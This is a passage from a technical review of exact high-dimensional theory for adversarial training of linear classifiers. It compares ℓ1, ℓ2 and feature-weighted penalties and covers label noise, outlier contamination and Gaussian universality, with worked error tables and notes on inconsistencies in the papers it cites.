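At a fixed λ, the robust error with ℓ1 can slightly exceed 50%. The fitted exponents imply that the gain in clean accuracy, proportional to α^0.91, shrinks faster than the boundary error, proportional to α^0.51, as α decreases, so the boundary error is larger than the gain when α is small enough. Tuning λ can avoid this by making the weights even sparser.

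The strong-penalty calculation shows where an ℓ1 penalty is useful. The table compares a strong ℓ2 penalty alone with the same penalty plus the best ℓ1 term, for the hinge loss, a Gaussian teacher and equal budgets in training and testing:

| Sample ratio α | Rescaled ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 penalty only | With the best ℓ1 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 43.3% | 41.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 48.4% | 47.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 57.2% | 49.7% |
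| 0.01 | 0.2 | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 62.8% | 50.0% |

The ℓ1 term lowers robust error by 1.4 points in the first two rows and by up to 12.8 points in the others. But in the last three rows, the best result barely beats a constant prediction, if at all. At α = 0.01 and a budget of 0.2, the best ℓ1 term keeps only about one weight in 700. The resulting classifier uses one or two of 1,000 features, which makes it hard to attack but also means it has learned almost nothing.

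The published curves for moderate λ show robust errors between roughly 46% and 52% at α = 0.1 for every order from 1 to 3, with tuned λ and ℓ∞ budgets from 0.1 to 0.3. At α = 1, the errors run from about 25% to 45%, so the choice of norm there can improve a classifier that is already useful. The differences on the ℓ1/ℓ2 map are largest where data are scarce and the budget is large, but even the better penalty is probably close to guessing there, so the smaller differences at moderate α matter more to someone deploying a classifier.

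A robust error near 50% is partly a result of the theory counting the original label as correct even when the attacker pushes an input across the teacher's own boundary. A Gaussian teacher would itself have a robust error of 31% under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 and 13% under a budget of 0.2. *On the existence of consistent adversarial attacks in high-dimensional linear classification* (2025) treats only vulnerability to consistent attacks, which leave the true label unchanged, as a failure of the model. The ℓ1/ℓ2 map does not make this distinction. Counting only consistent attacks would lower the robust errors above and could change the size of the gap between norms.

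### Comparison with the generalisation bounds

The generalisation bounds contain an attack term proportional to ε/√n times the largest dual norm that the penalty allows. This suggests that the dual norm matters more as the attack budget ε grows and the sample size n shrinks, and the exact results are consistent with this. They also show that an ℓ2 penalty suits a dense teacher when there is no attack.

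For an ℓ3/2 attack, the exact results favour an order r that moves towards 3 as the attack grows. Awasthi and colleagues could recommend every r from 1 to 3 because the attack term is the same across that range at equal radius. Comparing the smallest classes that contain the teacher also favours r = 3. With 1,000 Gaussian weights, the teacher's ℓ2 norm is about 2.7 times its ℓ3 norm, so the attack term is about 2.7 times as large under an ℓ2 constraint as under an ℓ3 constraint.

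For ℓ∞ attacks on a dense teacher, the bounds give little reason to prefer ℓ1, but under the exact theory it can be ahead by up to about 10 points. The attack terms in the bounds are equal for ℓ1 and ℓ2 if the teacher's weights all have the same magnitude, and they differ by only a quarter if the teacher is Gaussian. The standard terms slightly favour ℓ2.

The attack term is also too small to explain such a gap. For an ℓ2 class with Gaussian inputs of length about √d, the ratio of the attack term to the standard term is ε/2, where ε is the budget before rescaling. With d = 1,000 features and a rescaled budget of 0.5, ε is 0.016, and the attack adds less than 1% to the complexity. This share shrinks as d grows, so the attack barely affects the bounds in the proportional limit.

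As in the simulations by Tsilivis and colleagues, the bounds do not capture the effect because they depend on the norms of the teacher rather than the trained weights. A Gaussian teacher has P/√q = 0.80, and an ℓ2 penalty produces weights with nearly the same ratio. At α = 0.1, an ℓ1 penalty produces weights with a ratio of at most √0.1, or about 0.32, whether or not the teacher is sparse.

### A test on handwritten digits

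Vilucchio and colleagues also tested the ranking on real images. They trained linear classifiers to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST, using ℓ∞ adversarial training on subsets of different sizes. They fixed λ at 0.001 for all norms and measured both errors on 1,000 test images. The ℓ1 penalty did best, and they concluded that the results closely match the Gaussian theory.

The paper gives the two attack budgets as 1 and 2, which must be in rescaled units. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then get much more than half of them right, but the reported robust errors are only about 1%. Dividing by √784 = 28, as in the paper's theory for ℓ∞ attacks, gives 0.036 and 0.071 per pixel. These are mild attacks for MNIST, where Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 and Tsilivis and colleagues used 0.2. The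 paper is also inconsistent about which norms it compares, listing r = 1, 2 and 3 in the plot's legend but 1, 2 and ∞ in the description. It links to no code that would settle either point.

The evidence for ℓ1 from this test is weak. All the errors lie between about 0.2% and 1.3%, or 2 to 13 mistakes in 1,000 digit images, so the norms differ by only a few mistakes. Every norm also used the same λ, so some of ℓ1's lead may come from that penalty strength suiting it better.

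The task probably favours sparse weights. A 1 usually has ink in the centre of the image and a 0 usually does not, so a few central pixels carry most of the information. An ℓ1 penalty would then help even without an attack, as it does for any sparse teacher. The Gaussian theory makes the more surprising prediction that ℓ1 can give the lowest robust error even when the teacher uses every feature. Testing this prediction on real data would require a task with many weakly informative features, with λ tuned for each norm.

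## Attacks that weigh features unevenly (2024–2026)

An ℓp budget treats all features alike, because swapping two coordinates of a perturbation doesn't change its norm. Vilucchio and colleagues consider this reasonable for independent features of equal variance, but limiting for structured data. In photographs, for instance, overall brightness varies much more between images than fine texture does, so a change that is negligible compared with the normal variation in brightness can be large compared with the variation in texture. Some features may also be harder for an attacker to alter.

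A feature-weighted norm takes such differences into account. Give each feature j a price aⱼ above zero, and limit the attacker to perturbations with

a₁δ₁² + … + a_d δ_d² ≤ ε².

In matrix notation, the norm is √(δᵀΣδ), where Σ has the weights on its diagonal. When all the weights are 1, this is the ℓ2 norm. With weights of 1 and 4 and a budget of 1, an attacker can change the first feature by 1 or the second by 0.5. If Σ also has nonzero entries off the diagonal, the weights apply to combinations of features given by the eigenvectors of Σ.

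To find the dual norm, we divide each weight by √aⱼ and multiply each perturbation by it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

⟨w, δ⟩ = Σ (wⱼ/√aⱼ)(√aⱼ δⱼ) ≤ ε √(w₁²/a₁ + … + w_d²/a_d),

and some perturbation attains this value. The dual norm is therefore √(wᵀΣ⁻¹w), in which weights on cheap features count most.

The coefficients that limit perturbations to each feature in training can differ from the attacker's, so we write tⱼ for the training coefficients. A lower tⱼ allows larger perturbations to feature j during training, which gives that feature more protection. The explicit penalty can also treat features differently, with a coefficient bⱼ on each squared weight: (λ/2)(b₁w₁² + … + b_d w_d²).

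### The block feature model

In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024, presented at AISTATS 2025), Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues analysed feature-weighted attacks and training perturbations with an ordinary ℓ2 penalty. Their matrices are the inverses of those used here, so a large entry in the paper marks a feature that is easy to perturb.

Their block feature model divides the features into a few blocks. All features in a block have the same variance vⱼ and the same typical size of teacher weight, and the attacks weigh them equally. The inputs are Gaussian, and the teacher's noisy score determines the label, as before.

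Two numbers describe how well the features serve the task. Usefulness is the average of the label times the teacher's score. Robustness is the same average after the worst perturbation within the budget. If ρ is the average of vⱼw⋆ⱼ² over the features and τ is the label noise, then

usefulness = √(2/π) ρ/√(ρ + τ²),

robustness = usefulness − ε √(average of w⋆ⱼ²/aⱼ).

For a single block, we count only that block's share of the score and of the attack. Suppose two blocks of equal size have variances of 4 and 1, and teacher weights of 0.5 and 1. The attack norm gives every feature a weight of 1, and there is no label noise. Both blocks contribute equally to the teacher's score, so each has a usefulness of 0.40. Under a budget of 0.5, the high-variance block has a robustness of 0.22 and the low-variance block only 0.05. The low-variance features need larger teacher weights to contribute as much,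 which an attacker can exploit.

### Exact errors with an ℓ2 penalty

The formulas for clean and boundary error have the same form as for ℓp attacks, but the overlap m and the mean square q now weight each feature by its variance, and the width of the vulnerable band depends on the average of ŵⱼ²/aⱼ. Tanner and colleagues proved this by studying generalised approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that solves the training problem when it converges. A few numbers describe the algorithm's progress. Simulations with 1,000 features agreed well with the theory.

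The self-consistent equations are simpler than for general ℓp penalties because the formula for each trained weight is explicit. In the notation of the earlier equations, it is

ŵⱼ = (m̂vⱼw⋆ⱼ + √(q̂vⱼ) ξⱼ) / (V̂vⱼ + λ + 2P̂/tⱼ),

where ξⱼ is standard Gaussian noise. The last term in the denominator comes from the training perturbations, and it shrinks the weights on features with low training prices the most.

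With plenty of data, m̂, V̂ and P̂ grow in proportion to α, while the noise grows only like √α and λ stays fixed. The noise and the explicit penalty then become negligible, and the trained weights approach a multiple of

w⋆ⱼ / (1 + κ/(tⱼvⱼ)), where κ = 2P̂/V̂.

If there is only one block, the product tⱼvⱼ is the same for every feature, so the trained weights point in the teacher's direction at any training budget. Tanner and colleagues proved that, for large α, clean and robust error then differ from those of ordinary training by at most a constant divided by α. Taheri and colleagues had found the same insensitivity to the training budget for ℓ2 attacks on Gaussian mixtures. With unlimited data, adversarial training can therefore change the errors only if the features differ.

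### Which features to protect

With two or more blocks, training can move weight from vulnerable features to robust ones. In the example above, let s be the fraction of the low-variance block's teacher weights that training keeps, relative to the high-variance block. For unlimited data and a test budget of 0.5, the error formulas give:

| Relative weight s | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
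|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2% | 26.1% | 36.4% |
| 1 (teacher's direction) | 0.0% | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| 0.75 | 4.5% | 23.7% | 28.2% |
| 0.5 | 10.2% | 16.7% | 27.0% |
| 0.25 | 17.2% | 12.6% | 29.8% |
| 0 | 25.0% | 10.8% | 35.8% |

Halving the weights on the vulnerable features lowers robust error by almost four points but raises clean error from zero to 10%. Dropping those features is worse than leaving their weights unchanged.

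Tanner and colleagues compared three ways of dividing protection between equally useful blocks of robust and non-robust features: mostly on the robust features, evenly, or mostly on the non-robust features. At large sample ratios, giving the non-robust features more protection raised clean error and lowered boundary error. Robust error fell in some cases and rose in others.

They concluded that uniform protection works well, which the limiting weights explain. When every feature's training coefficient is 1, the weights shrink by the factor 1 + κ/vⱼ, which is largest for low-variance features. These are also the vulnerable features under a uniform attack. In the example, increasing the training budget moves s from 1 towards 1/4, so a suitable budget can reach the best value in the table without anyone identifying the vulnerable features first. Concentrating protection on the robust block can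 push s above 1.

The proposition that formalises this trade-off appears to have its signs reversed. In the printed version, moving protection towards the robust block raises clean error and lowers boundary error, which contradicts the paper's discussion and the limiting weights. With the signs swapped, the paper's condition for an improvement makes sense. Moving protection away from the non-robust features then lowers robust error if the attack is weak enough. In the example, with a test budget of 0.1 instead of 0.5, robust error is 6.3% at s = 1 and 8.0% at s = 0.75.

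The paper also covers variances that fall off as a power of the feature's rank, a pattern common in natural images. A steeper fall leaves more features with low variance, and so more non-robust ones. In this model too, adversarial training with plenty of data raised clean error and lowered boundary error, but did not always reduce robust error. On the CIFAR10 and FashionMNIST image datasets, Tanner and colleagues found it effective either to protect all directions equally or to protect each in inverse proportion to its variance.

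### Directions that a designer can defend without loss

Whether protection reduces accuracy depends on the teacher as well as the variances. Tanner and colleagues used the same feature weights for the attack and the training perturbations, and compared attacks concentrated on directions that don't affect the teacher's output with attacks along the teacher's direction.

When the attack targeted directions orthogonal to the teacher, a large enough training budget reduced the boundary error to zero, making robust error equal to clean error. This held even when the directions were orthogonal only on average. If w⋆ⱼ is zero, the numerator in the formula for the corresponding trained weight contains only noise, so shrinking that weight reduces the attacker's influence without discarding any information about the label.

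Weights along the teacher's direction carry that information. When the attack targeted this direction, robust error was lowest at one training budget and rose on either side of it, so the designer has to tune the budget, for example by cross-validation.

Robustness can be "free" in practice only if the designer knows, or can learn from data, which directions are irrelevant. When data is scarce, the training perturbations shrink the weights on relevant and irrelevant features by the same factor if the features have equal variance and the attack weighs them equally.

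### Adding a feature-weighted penalty

For small training budgets, Tanner and colleagues approximated adversarial training by ordinary training plus two feature-weighted penalties whose coefficients depend on the data. One penalty is proportional to √(Σwⱼ²/tⱼ) and the other to its square. The approximation reproduced the learning curves qualitatively but was less stable numerically. Even when the attack weighted all features equally and the strength λ of an ordinary ℓ2 penalty was tuned to minimise clean error, that error still depended on the training budget at finite α.

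Vilucchio and colleagues extended the exact equations to any feature-weighted penalty, using the same prices for training and testing. In the formula for the trained weights, the denominator becomes

V̂vⱼ + λbⱼ + 2P̂/aⱼ.

The explicit penalty and the term from the attack now add up feature by feature. If the rates bⱼ are proportional to 1/aⱼ, the explicit penalty is in the dual norm and has the same shape as the attack term.

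The result requires the matrices for the data, the teacher, the attack and the penalty to share their eigenvectors. An attack that weights all features equally always meets its part of this condition. An attack whose weights vary from pixel to pixel generally doesn't if neighbouring pixels are correlated, because the eigenvectors of the data matrix are then patterns spread over many pixels.

### The complexity bound and the inverse matrix

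To explain which rates should work best, Vilucchio and colleagues used their general bound on adversarial Rademacher complexity, whose attack term contains the largest dual norm in the class. Take the class of weights with b₁w₁² + … + b_d w_d² ≤ W². Then

Σ wⱼ²/aⱼ = Σ (1/(aⱼbⱼ)) bⱼwⱼ² ≤ W² × the largest 1/(aⱼbⱼ).

Putting all the weight on the feature with the largest 1/(aⱼbⱼ) gives equality, so the largest dual norm is exactly W√(max 1/(aⱼbⱼ)). The bound becomes

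Rad_ε ≤ (W/√n) max over i of √(Σⱼ xᵢⱼ²/bⱼ) + (εW/(2√n)) √(max 1/(aⱼbⱼ)).

The same derivation applies to matrices with shared eigenvectors, using the coordinates along those eigenvectors. Under a plain ℓ2 penalty, all rates are 1 and the last factor is 1/√c, where c is the smallest weight in the attack constraint. A single easily perturbed feature then determines the attack term, however hard the others are to perturb.

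As with ℓp norms, no penalty gives a smaller attack term than the dual norm if each class is just large enough to contain the teacher. Among feature-weighted penalties, only those whose rates make all the products aⱼbⱼ equal reach this minimum for every teacher, so the penalty matrix must be proportional to the inverse of the attack matrix. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore recommend the inverse matrix.

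But setting the penalty rates to the inverse of the attack weights minimises only the attack term, and can raise the standard term. Suppose 1,000 features form two equal blocks with attack weights of 1 and 2.5, and every teacher weight and input entry has magnitude 1. Compared with an ℓ2 penalty, the inverse rates lower the attack term by 16% but raise the standard term by 11%. When ε = 0.3, the standard term is about 200 times as large as the attack term. The ℓ2 penalty therefore gives a smaller total bound unless ε exceeds about 41, which is more than the length of the inputs themselves (about 32).

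### The two-block experiments

Vilucchio and colleagues tested the recommendation on almost the same example, with Gaussian inputs and a Gaussian teacher. The two blocks had the same variance and the same typical teacher weights, and differed only in their attack-matrix entries, which were 1 and 2.5. The penalty matrices compared were the attack matrix, its inverse and the identity, which gives the ℓ2 penalty. All matrices had the same trace, so none was stronger merely because of its scale. The sample ratio ranged from 0.001 to 1, and the budget was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

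They report that the dual-norm penalty gave the lowest robust error and that its lead grew with ε. They supplement the theoretical curves with simulations using 1,000 features and ten random datasets.

The paper is inconsistent about which matrix this was. It defines the attack norm as √(δᵀΣδ), which makes √(wᵀΣ⁻¹w) the dual norm, and the complexity bounds follow this definition. However, the theorem on limiting errors measures the trained weights by ŵᵀΣŵ/d instead of ŵᵀΣ⁻¹ŵ/d. The first form fits the inverse convention of Tanner and colleagues. The October 2024 preprint by Vilucchio and colleagues has the same mismatch, and the published version doesn't link to code that would show which form the plots use.

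We can check the ranking independently in the strong-penalty limit with the hinge loss, which made the ℓ∞ case solvable by hand. The weights in each block are then proportional to

(m̂w⋆ + √q̂ ξ)/(b + x/a),

where a and b are the block's price and rate, and x is a positive number that grows with ε. Let the cheap block have a price of 1 and the expensive block a price of 2.5, both rescaled to average 1. Without label noise, the robust errors are:

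| Sample ratio α | Budget ε | Cheap block penalised 2.5 times as much (dual norm) | Equal rates (ℓ2) | Expensive block penalised 2.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 46.5% | 46.6% | 47.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 53.9% | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 34.3% | 33.1% | 35.3% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 42.3% | 42.3% | 45.0% |

Vilucchio and colleagues report that when data is scarce, the dual-norm penalty does best and its lead over ℓ2 grows with the attack budget. Under the definition of the attack norm, this penalty uses the inverse matrix, which they also name as the best choice. If the plots had used the printed theorem, the blocks of features that are easy and hard to attack would swap places, and the inverse matrix should come last. The mistake is therefore probably in the printed formula rather than the plots, but only the code could confirm this.

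At α = 1 and a budget of 0.1, ℓ2 does better in this calculation. The same trade-off appeared between ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties under ℓ∞ attacks. The gains are smaller here because a feature-weighted penalty shrinks the weights on features that are easy to perturb but doesn't set them to zero. Boundary error therefore doesn't vanish as α goes to zero, and robust error can exceed the 50% error of a constant prediction, as it does in the second row and in the published curves.

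In another experiment, Vilucchio and colleagues changed the entries of the attack matrix to 1 and 5 and fixed ε at 0.1 and λ at 0.001. They tried nine penalty matrices, going in steps from the attack matrix through the identity to the inverse of the attack matrix, and found that robust error fell along the way. They stopped at the inverse, so the experiment doesn't show whether a still more uneven penalty would do better. In the strong-penalty calculation with entries of 1 and 2.5, at α = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, robust error is 53.9% with the inverse matrix and 53.8% when the features with entry 1 are penalised about four times as much as the others, so the inverse is close to the best choice in that case, but not exactly the best.

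## Noisy labels and contaminated training data (2023–2026)

The exact comparisons of penalty norms used labels that always agree with the teacher. Real labels can be noisy or contaminated. Random label noise follows the same rule for every training and test example. Contamination means that a fraction of the training data comes from a different distribution, for instance because some annotators answered at random. Adversarial perturbation is a separate problem, in which someone changes a test input after training, within a budget, without changing its label.

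Noise, outliers and test-time attacks also call for different remedies. Noise averages out over many examples, so the usual responses are more data and a stronger penalty. Outliers can bias the weights however much data there is, so statisticians often change the loss to cap the influence of any single example. Defending against test-time attacks requires weights with a small dual norm. The term "robust" obscures these differences because papers use it for both outliers and attacks. *Asymptotic Characterisation of Robust Empirical Risk Minimisation Performance* (Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues, 2023) uses it for methods that tolerate outliers and involves no attacks. The 2026 paper on penalty norms, which has the same first author, uses "robust empirical risk minimisation" for adversarial training.

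### Random label noise

The probit model adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ to the teacher's score, so an input with a noiseless score of s gets the label +1 with probability Φ(s/τ). Wrong labels are therefore most likely near the teacher's boundary. With τ = 0.5, an input gets the wrong label 2.3% of the time if its noiseless score is 1 and 42% of the time if it is 0.1.

In the limiting error formulas, τ appears only next to the teacher's mean square ρ, in the sum ρ + τ². Weights that point exactly along the teacher have a correlation of √(ρ/(ρ + τ²)) with the noisy score, which gives

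lowest clean error = arctan(τ/√ρ)/π.

For ρ = 1, this floor is 14.8% when τ = 0.5 and 25% when τ = 1. No choice of norm can lower it, because the test labels contain the same noise as the training labels.

Noise changes boundary error as well. For perfectly aligned weights and an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.2, the formulas give:

| Noise level τ | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
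| 0 | 0.0% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 8.6% | 33.6% |

Robust error rises by less than clean error because many of the inputs with wrong labels lie so close to the decision boundary that an attacker could have flipped their predictions anyway. These inputs already counted towards robust error, so they increase only clean error.

With an ℓ2 penalty, Tanner and colleagues proved that robust error levels off at a constant as the sample ratio α grows, and that this constant can be zero only if τ and the attack budget are both zero. Taheri and colleagues allow any random rule that turns the teacher's score into a label, such as the logistic rule, which assigns +1 to a score s with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If the scores have variance 1, even perfectly aligned weights are wrong about 32.5% of the time under this rule, roughly as with probit noise of τ = 1.6.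 Their main plots instead use Gaussian mixtures, where errors come from the overlap between the two classes.

The theory in Vilucchio et al. (2026) covers probit noise for every penalty norm, but the paper's main comparisons are noiseless, so they do not establish how the norms rank when labels are noisy.

Noise also limits the range of sample ratios over which the optimiser can determine the outcome. Without noise, the teacher separates the training data, however many points there are. Taheri and colleagues report from earlier work that, with noise, a linear classifier can separate the data only up to a threshold sample ratio, which is above 2 and depends on the rule that generates the labels. They conjecture that a similar threshold exists for data under attack and that it falls as the attack budget grows. Above the threshold, the max-margin results for different optimisers no longer apply.

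### A model of outliers

The outlier paper deals with linear regression in the proportional limit. The inputs and the teacher's weights are standard Gaussian, and y⋆ = ⟨w⋆, x⟩/√d is the clean label. The learner sees

y⋆ plus noise of variance Δ_in, with probability 1 − η,

βy⋆ plus noise of variance Δ_out, with probability η.

Here η is the fraction of outliers, and β is the share of the teacher's signal that remains in their labels. When β = 0, an outlier's label is pure noise. The inputs stay clean. George Box and George Tiao introduced this kind of two-part noise in 1968.

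The learner minimises the total loss plus the ridge penalty (λ/2)‖w‖₂². Vilucchio and colleagues compare three losses, which differ in how much a large residual influences the weights. Under the squared loss, a residual's influence is proportional to its size. Under the absolute loss, all residuals have equal influence. The Huber loss behaves like the squared loss for residuals smaller than a scale a and like the absolute loss for larger ones. With a = 1, a residual of 10 therefore has no more influence than a residual of 1.

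They measure two errors. Generalisation error is the average squared error on new data with the same proportion of outliers. Estimation error is ‖w − w⋆‖₂²/d, which for these inputs equals the average squared error on clean, noiseless data. A designer who regards the outliers as data-collection mistakes will usually care about estimation error.

The benchmark is the Bayes-optimal estimator, which is given the probabilities in the model and makes the best possible use of the data. Its estimation error goes to zero like 1/α. An estimator is consistent if its error approaches the Bayes-optimal error as α grows.

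### The right direction and the wrong length

With unlimited data, all three losses find the teacher's direction, whatever the outliers are like. The length of the weights can still be wrong. Under the squared loss, the reason is simple. On average, the labels contain only 1 − η + ηβ times the teacher's signal, so the learned weights approach

(1 − η + ηβ)w⋆.

These weights minimise generalisation error because new data contain the same outliers, but they do not minimise estimation error. With 30% outliers and β = 0, the learned weights are 0.7w⋆, so the estimation error is 0.3² = 0.09.

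The other losses reduce this bias without removing it. For Δ_in = 1 and Δ_out = 5, one of the cases that Vilucchio and colleagues plot, we can find the limit of the absolute loss by balancing the effect of the ordinary points against that of the outliers. This gives learned weights of about 0.85w⋆ and an estimation error of about 0.024. A ridge penalty can only shorten the weights further, so tuning λ ≥ 0 does not help. The paper's theorem confirms that all three losses are inconsistent for estimation error when β is below 1, and shows that they are consistent when β is above 1. When β is above 1, the outliers make the weights too long, and a positive penalty can correct that.

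For generalisation error, the squared loss is always consistent, and so is the Huber loss if its scale is tuned. The absolute loss and the Huber loss with a fixed scale can fail. For β below 1, they are consistent only if

Δ_out − Δ_in ≥ (1 − β)²(2η − 1).

This condition compares the two groups' residuals at the weight length that minimises generalisation error. If the outliers have the larger residuals, the absolute loss gives them less influence than the squared loss does, so the weights come out too long and a penalty can shorten them. If the outliers have the smaller residuals, the weights come out too short, and no positive penalty can lengthen them. For example, with 60% outliers, β = 0, Δ_in = 1 and Δ_out = 0.5, the best weights are 0.4w⋆, but minimising the absolute loss gives about 0.29w⋆.

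The remedy, which Vilucchio and colleagues call calibration, is to multiply the learned weights by a constant. To reduce generalisation error, the designer can choose the constant using held-out data with the usual share of outliers. This fails for estimation error, because the shorter weights also score better on such data. The designer then needs either a clean held-out set or another way to know the right length.

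A negative ridge penalty would also lengthen the weights. With the squared loss, the training problem remains convex for λ down to −(1 − √α)², and Vilucchio and colleagues show that this range is enough to restore consistency when data are plentiful. With the other two losses, any negative λ makes the objective unbounded below, because these losses grow only linearly with the weights.

In classification, only the direction of the weights matters, so outliers that don't change it would do no lasting harm. In regression, correcting for contamination can conflict with defending against attacks. If a quarter of the training labels are pure noise, the squared loss gives 0.75w⋆ with unlimited data. In the regression example of Javanmard and colleagues, these weights had a lower adversarial risk than w⋆, so calibrating them back to w⋆ would improve the standard risk but worsen the adversarial risk.

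### Choosing the loss and the strength of the penalty

With a limited amount of data, outliers also make the learned direction less accurate. Under the squared loss, we can work out how much stronger the ridge penalty should be. For β = 0, the equations in the outlier paper are the same as for ordinary ridge regression with a weaker teacher, (1 − η)w⋆, and noise of variance

(1 − η)Δ_in + ηΔ_out + η(1 − η).

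The last term arises because the signal is present in some labels and missing from others. For a Gaussian teacher, the best λ in ridge regression is the noise variance divided by the teacher's mean square, so the penalty that minimises generalisation error is

λ = ((1 − η)Δ_in + ηΔ_out + η(1 − η)) / (1 − η)².

For Δ_in = 1 and Δ_out = 5, this gives λ = 1 without outliers, 1.8 with 10% outliers and 4.9 with 30%. λ does not depend on the sample ratio. As η approaches 1, the labels contain almost no signal and the best prediction is zero, so λ goes to infinity, as in the curves that Vilucchio and colleagues computed.

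The formula applies only if the test data contain the same outliers. The penalty that minimises estimation error is weaker when data are plentiful, since any positive λ moves the weights further from w⋆.

A loss that caps the influence of outliers does not always improve on the squared loss. In the paper's plots with ten data points per feature, the tuned Huber loss and the squared loss both come close to the Bayes-optimal error when outliers are rare. The absolute loss does not, because it is inefficient under ordinary Gaussian noise. As Δ_out decreases, the best Huber scale reaches infinity at a finite value of Δ_out, below which the tuned Huber loss is identical to the squared loss. The tuned Huber loss helps most when outliers are very noisy and make up an intermediate share of the data. For rare but very noisy outliers, its advantage shrinks as the number of data points per feature grows.

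In these plots, the error of the three losses always rose as the outliers became more extreme. The Bayes-optimal error rose and then fell, presumably because an ideal learner can recognise and ignore labels that are far out of range.

Heavy-tailed label noise produces large values often enough that its variance may be infinite. Under the squared loss, the best λ is proportional to the noise variance, so with infinite variance no finite penalty is strong enough in this theory. Under the Huber loss, the derivative with respect to each residual is at most a in magnitude, so the random part of each learned weight stays bounded and a finite λ can control it. This suggests changing the loss first and tuning the penalty afterwards. The argument covers heavy tails only in the labels. An input with very large entries can still have a large effect on the weights, because the gradient for each weight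 is also proportional to the corresponding feature. In 2023, Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues derived exact asymptotics for regression with heavy-tailed data.

Adversarial training responds only partly to outliers in regression, so it is no substitute for the Huber loss. Outliers strengthen its penalty on the dual norm, which is proportional to the average absolute residual. If 90% of the residuals have a standard deviation of 1 and 10% have a standard deviation of 10, the average absolute residual is 1.9 times what it would be without outliers, and this penalty nearly doubles. However, the loss is still quadratic in the residual, so an outlier affects the fit as much as it does in ordinary least squares, and slightly more because the attack adds to its residual.

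### When noise should change the norm

Without an attack, there is a simple reason to change only the strength of the penalty. In regression with Gaussian noise, the most probable weights given the data minimise half the sum of squared residuals plus

noise variance × −log(prior probability of w).

The noise scales the penalty, and the distribution of the teacher's weights determines the penalty's shape. If the teacher's weights are Gaussian, the penalty is ℓ2 at every noise level. The most probable weights are then also the best estimate, which is not true for every kind of teacher.

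This conclusion also holds for an ℓ2 attack on a classifier with a Gaussian teacher, because the ℓ2 penalty suits both the teacher and the attack. Noise justifies strengthening the ℓ2 penalty but not replacing it.

With noisy labels, the best penalty norm under an ℓ∞ attack should also move towards ℓ1 at a smaller attack budget than with clean labels. This is an inference from the error formulas, because none of the papers above compares penalty norms at different noise levels. An ℓ1 penalty gives up some alignment with the teacher for a narrower vulnerable band, and noise reduces the benefit of alignment. Raising the cosine between the weights and the teacher from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers clean error by 6.1 percentage points without noise, but by only 2.8 points when τ = 1. The benefit of a narrower band hardly changes, since boundary error remains roughly 0.4 times the width of the band.

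Noise in the training labels also favours the ℓ1 penalty. In the strong-penalty limit with the hinge loss, the signal-to-noise ratio of each learned weight is proportional to √(α/(ρ + τ²)). With ρ = 1, label noise of τ = 1 lowers this ratio as much as halving the training data would, and the ℓ1 penalty has the advantage when data are scarce.

We can extend the calculation to contamination by giving a fraction η of the training points random labels and testing on clean ones. The random labels have no correlation with the inputs, so they multiply the signal in the learned weights by 1 − η and leave the noise and the attack's threshold unchanged. The next table combines both cases with an ℓ∞ attack, for a Gaussian teacher, α = 1 and a rescaled budget of 0.5 in training and testing:

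| Labels | ℓ2 penalty only | With the best ℓ1 term | Weights set to zero by the best ℓ1 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.3% | 41.9% | 67% |
| Probit noise, τ = 0.5 | 46.8% | 44.8% | 77% |
| Probit noise, τ = 1 | 52.1% | 48.4% | 93% |
| 30% random labels in training only | 47.7% | 45.6% | 80% |

The first two columns of percentages are robust errors. The gain from the ℓ1 term grows from 1.4 points with clean labels to 3.7 points with the strongest noise, and the best classifier becomes much sparser. At a budget of 0.2, the gain also grows, but only from less than 0.2 points to about 0.6, so the choice of norm still matters little.

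The learned weights in the last two rows contain almost the same signal. The errors differ mainly because probit noise also affects the test labels, while the contamination affects only the training data. At τ = 1, the ℓ2 classifier has a higher error than a constant prediction, which is wrong 50% of the time, and even the best ℓ1 term improves on that baseline by less than two percentage points.

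This calculation probably understates the harm that contamination can do. Random labels are mild outliers, because a label of +1 or −1 can't be extreme and the slope of the hinge loss is never steeper than 1. Someone who deliberately chose the wrong labels could turn the learned weights away from the teacher. An ℓ1 penalty doesn't protect against this in general, because it would keep a false feature that the wrong labels made look predictive.

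## Beyond linear models with Gaussian inputs (2022–2026)

The exact error formulas assume a linear model and Gaussian inputs, and a neural network trained on photographs satisfies neither assumption. Theorists have relaxed these assumptions separately, and the advice about norms becomes less definite as the models become more realistic.

### Gaussian universality

In many high-dimensional problems, the training and test errors depend on the inputs only through their means and covariances, so Gaussian inputs with the same means and covariances give the same errors in the limit. This is called Gaussian universality. It arises because a linear score adds up one contribution per feature and, as in the central limit theorem, the sum is close to Gaussian if no contribution dominates, even when the individual features are not. Vilucchio and colleagues use universality only to motivate their Gaussian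 model and do not prove it for adversarial training.

Universality is plausible for adversarial training of linear models, since the attack term ε‖w‖* does not involve the inputs. But the condition that no contribution dominates is most likely to fail when the weights are sparse. Suppose each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that its mean and variance match those of a standard Gaussian. If the teacher and the classifier both use a single feature, no ℓ∞ attack smaller than 1 can flip a prediction, whereas with Gaussian features an attack of 0.1 flips 8% of predictions. This problem disappears in the proportional limit, where the number of features that an ℓ1 penalty keeps still grows with d, but on a real dataset with few training points the penalty may keep only a handful.

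Universality proofs have become more general. *Entrywise dynamics and universality of general first order methods* (2024) extends earlier results for regularised estimators, which covered only special random matrices or strongly convex problems with the squared loss. *Universality of High-Dimensional Logistic Regression and a Novel CGMT under Dependence* (2025) covers logistic regression on dependent training points, such as an example and altered copies of it.

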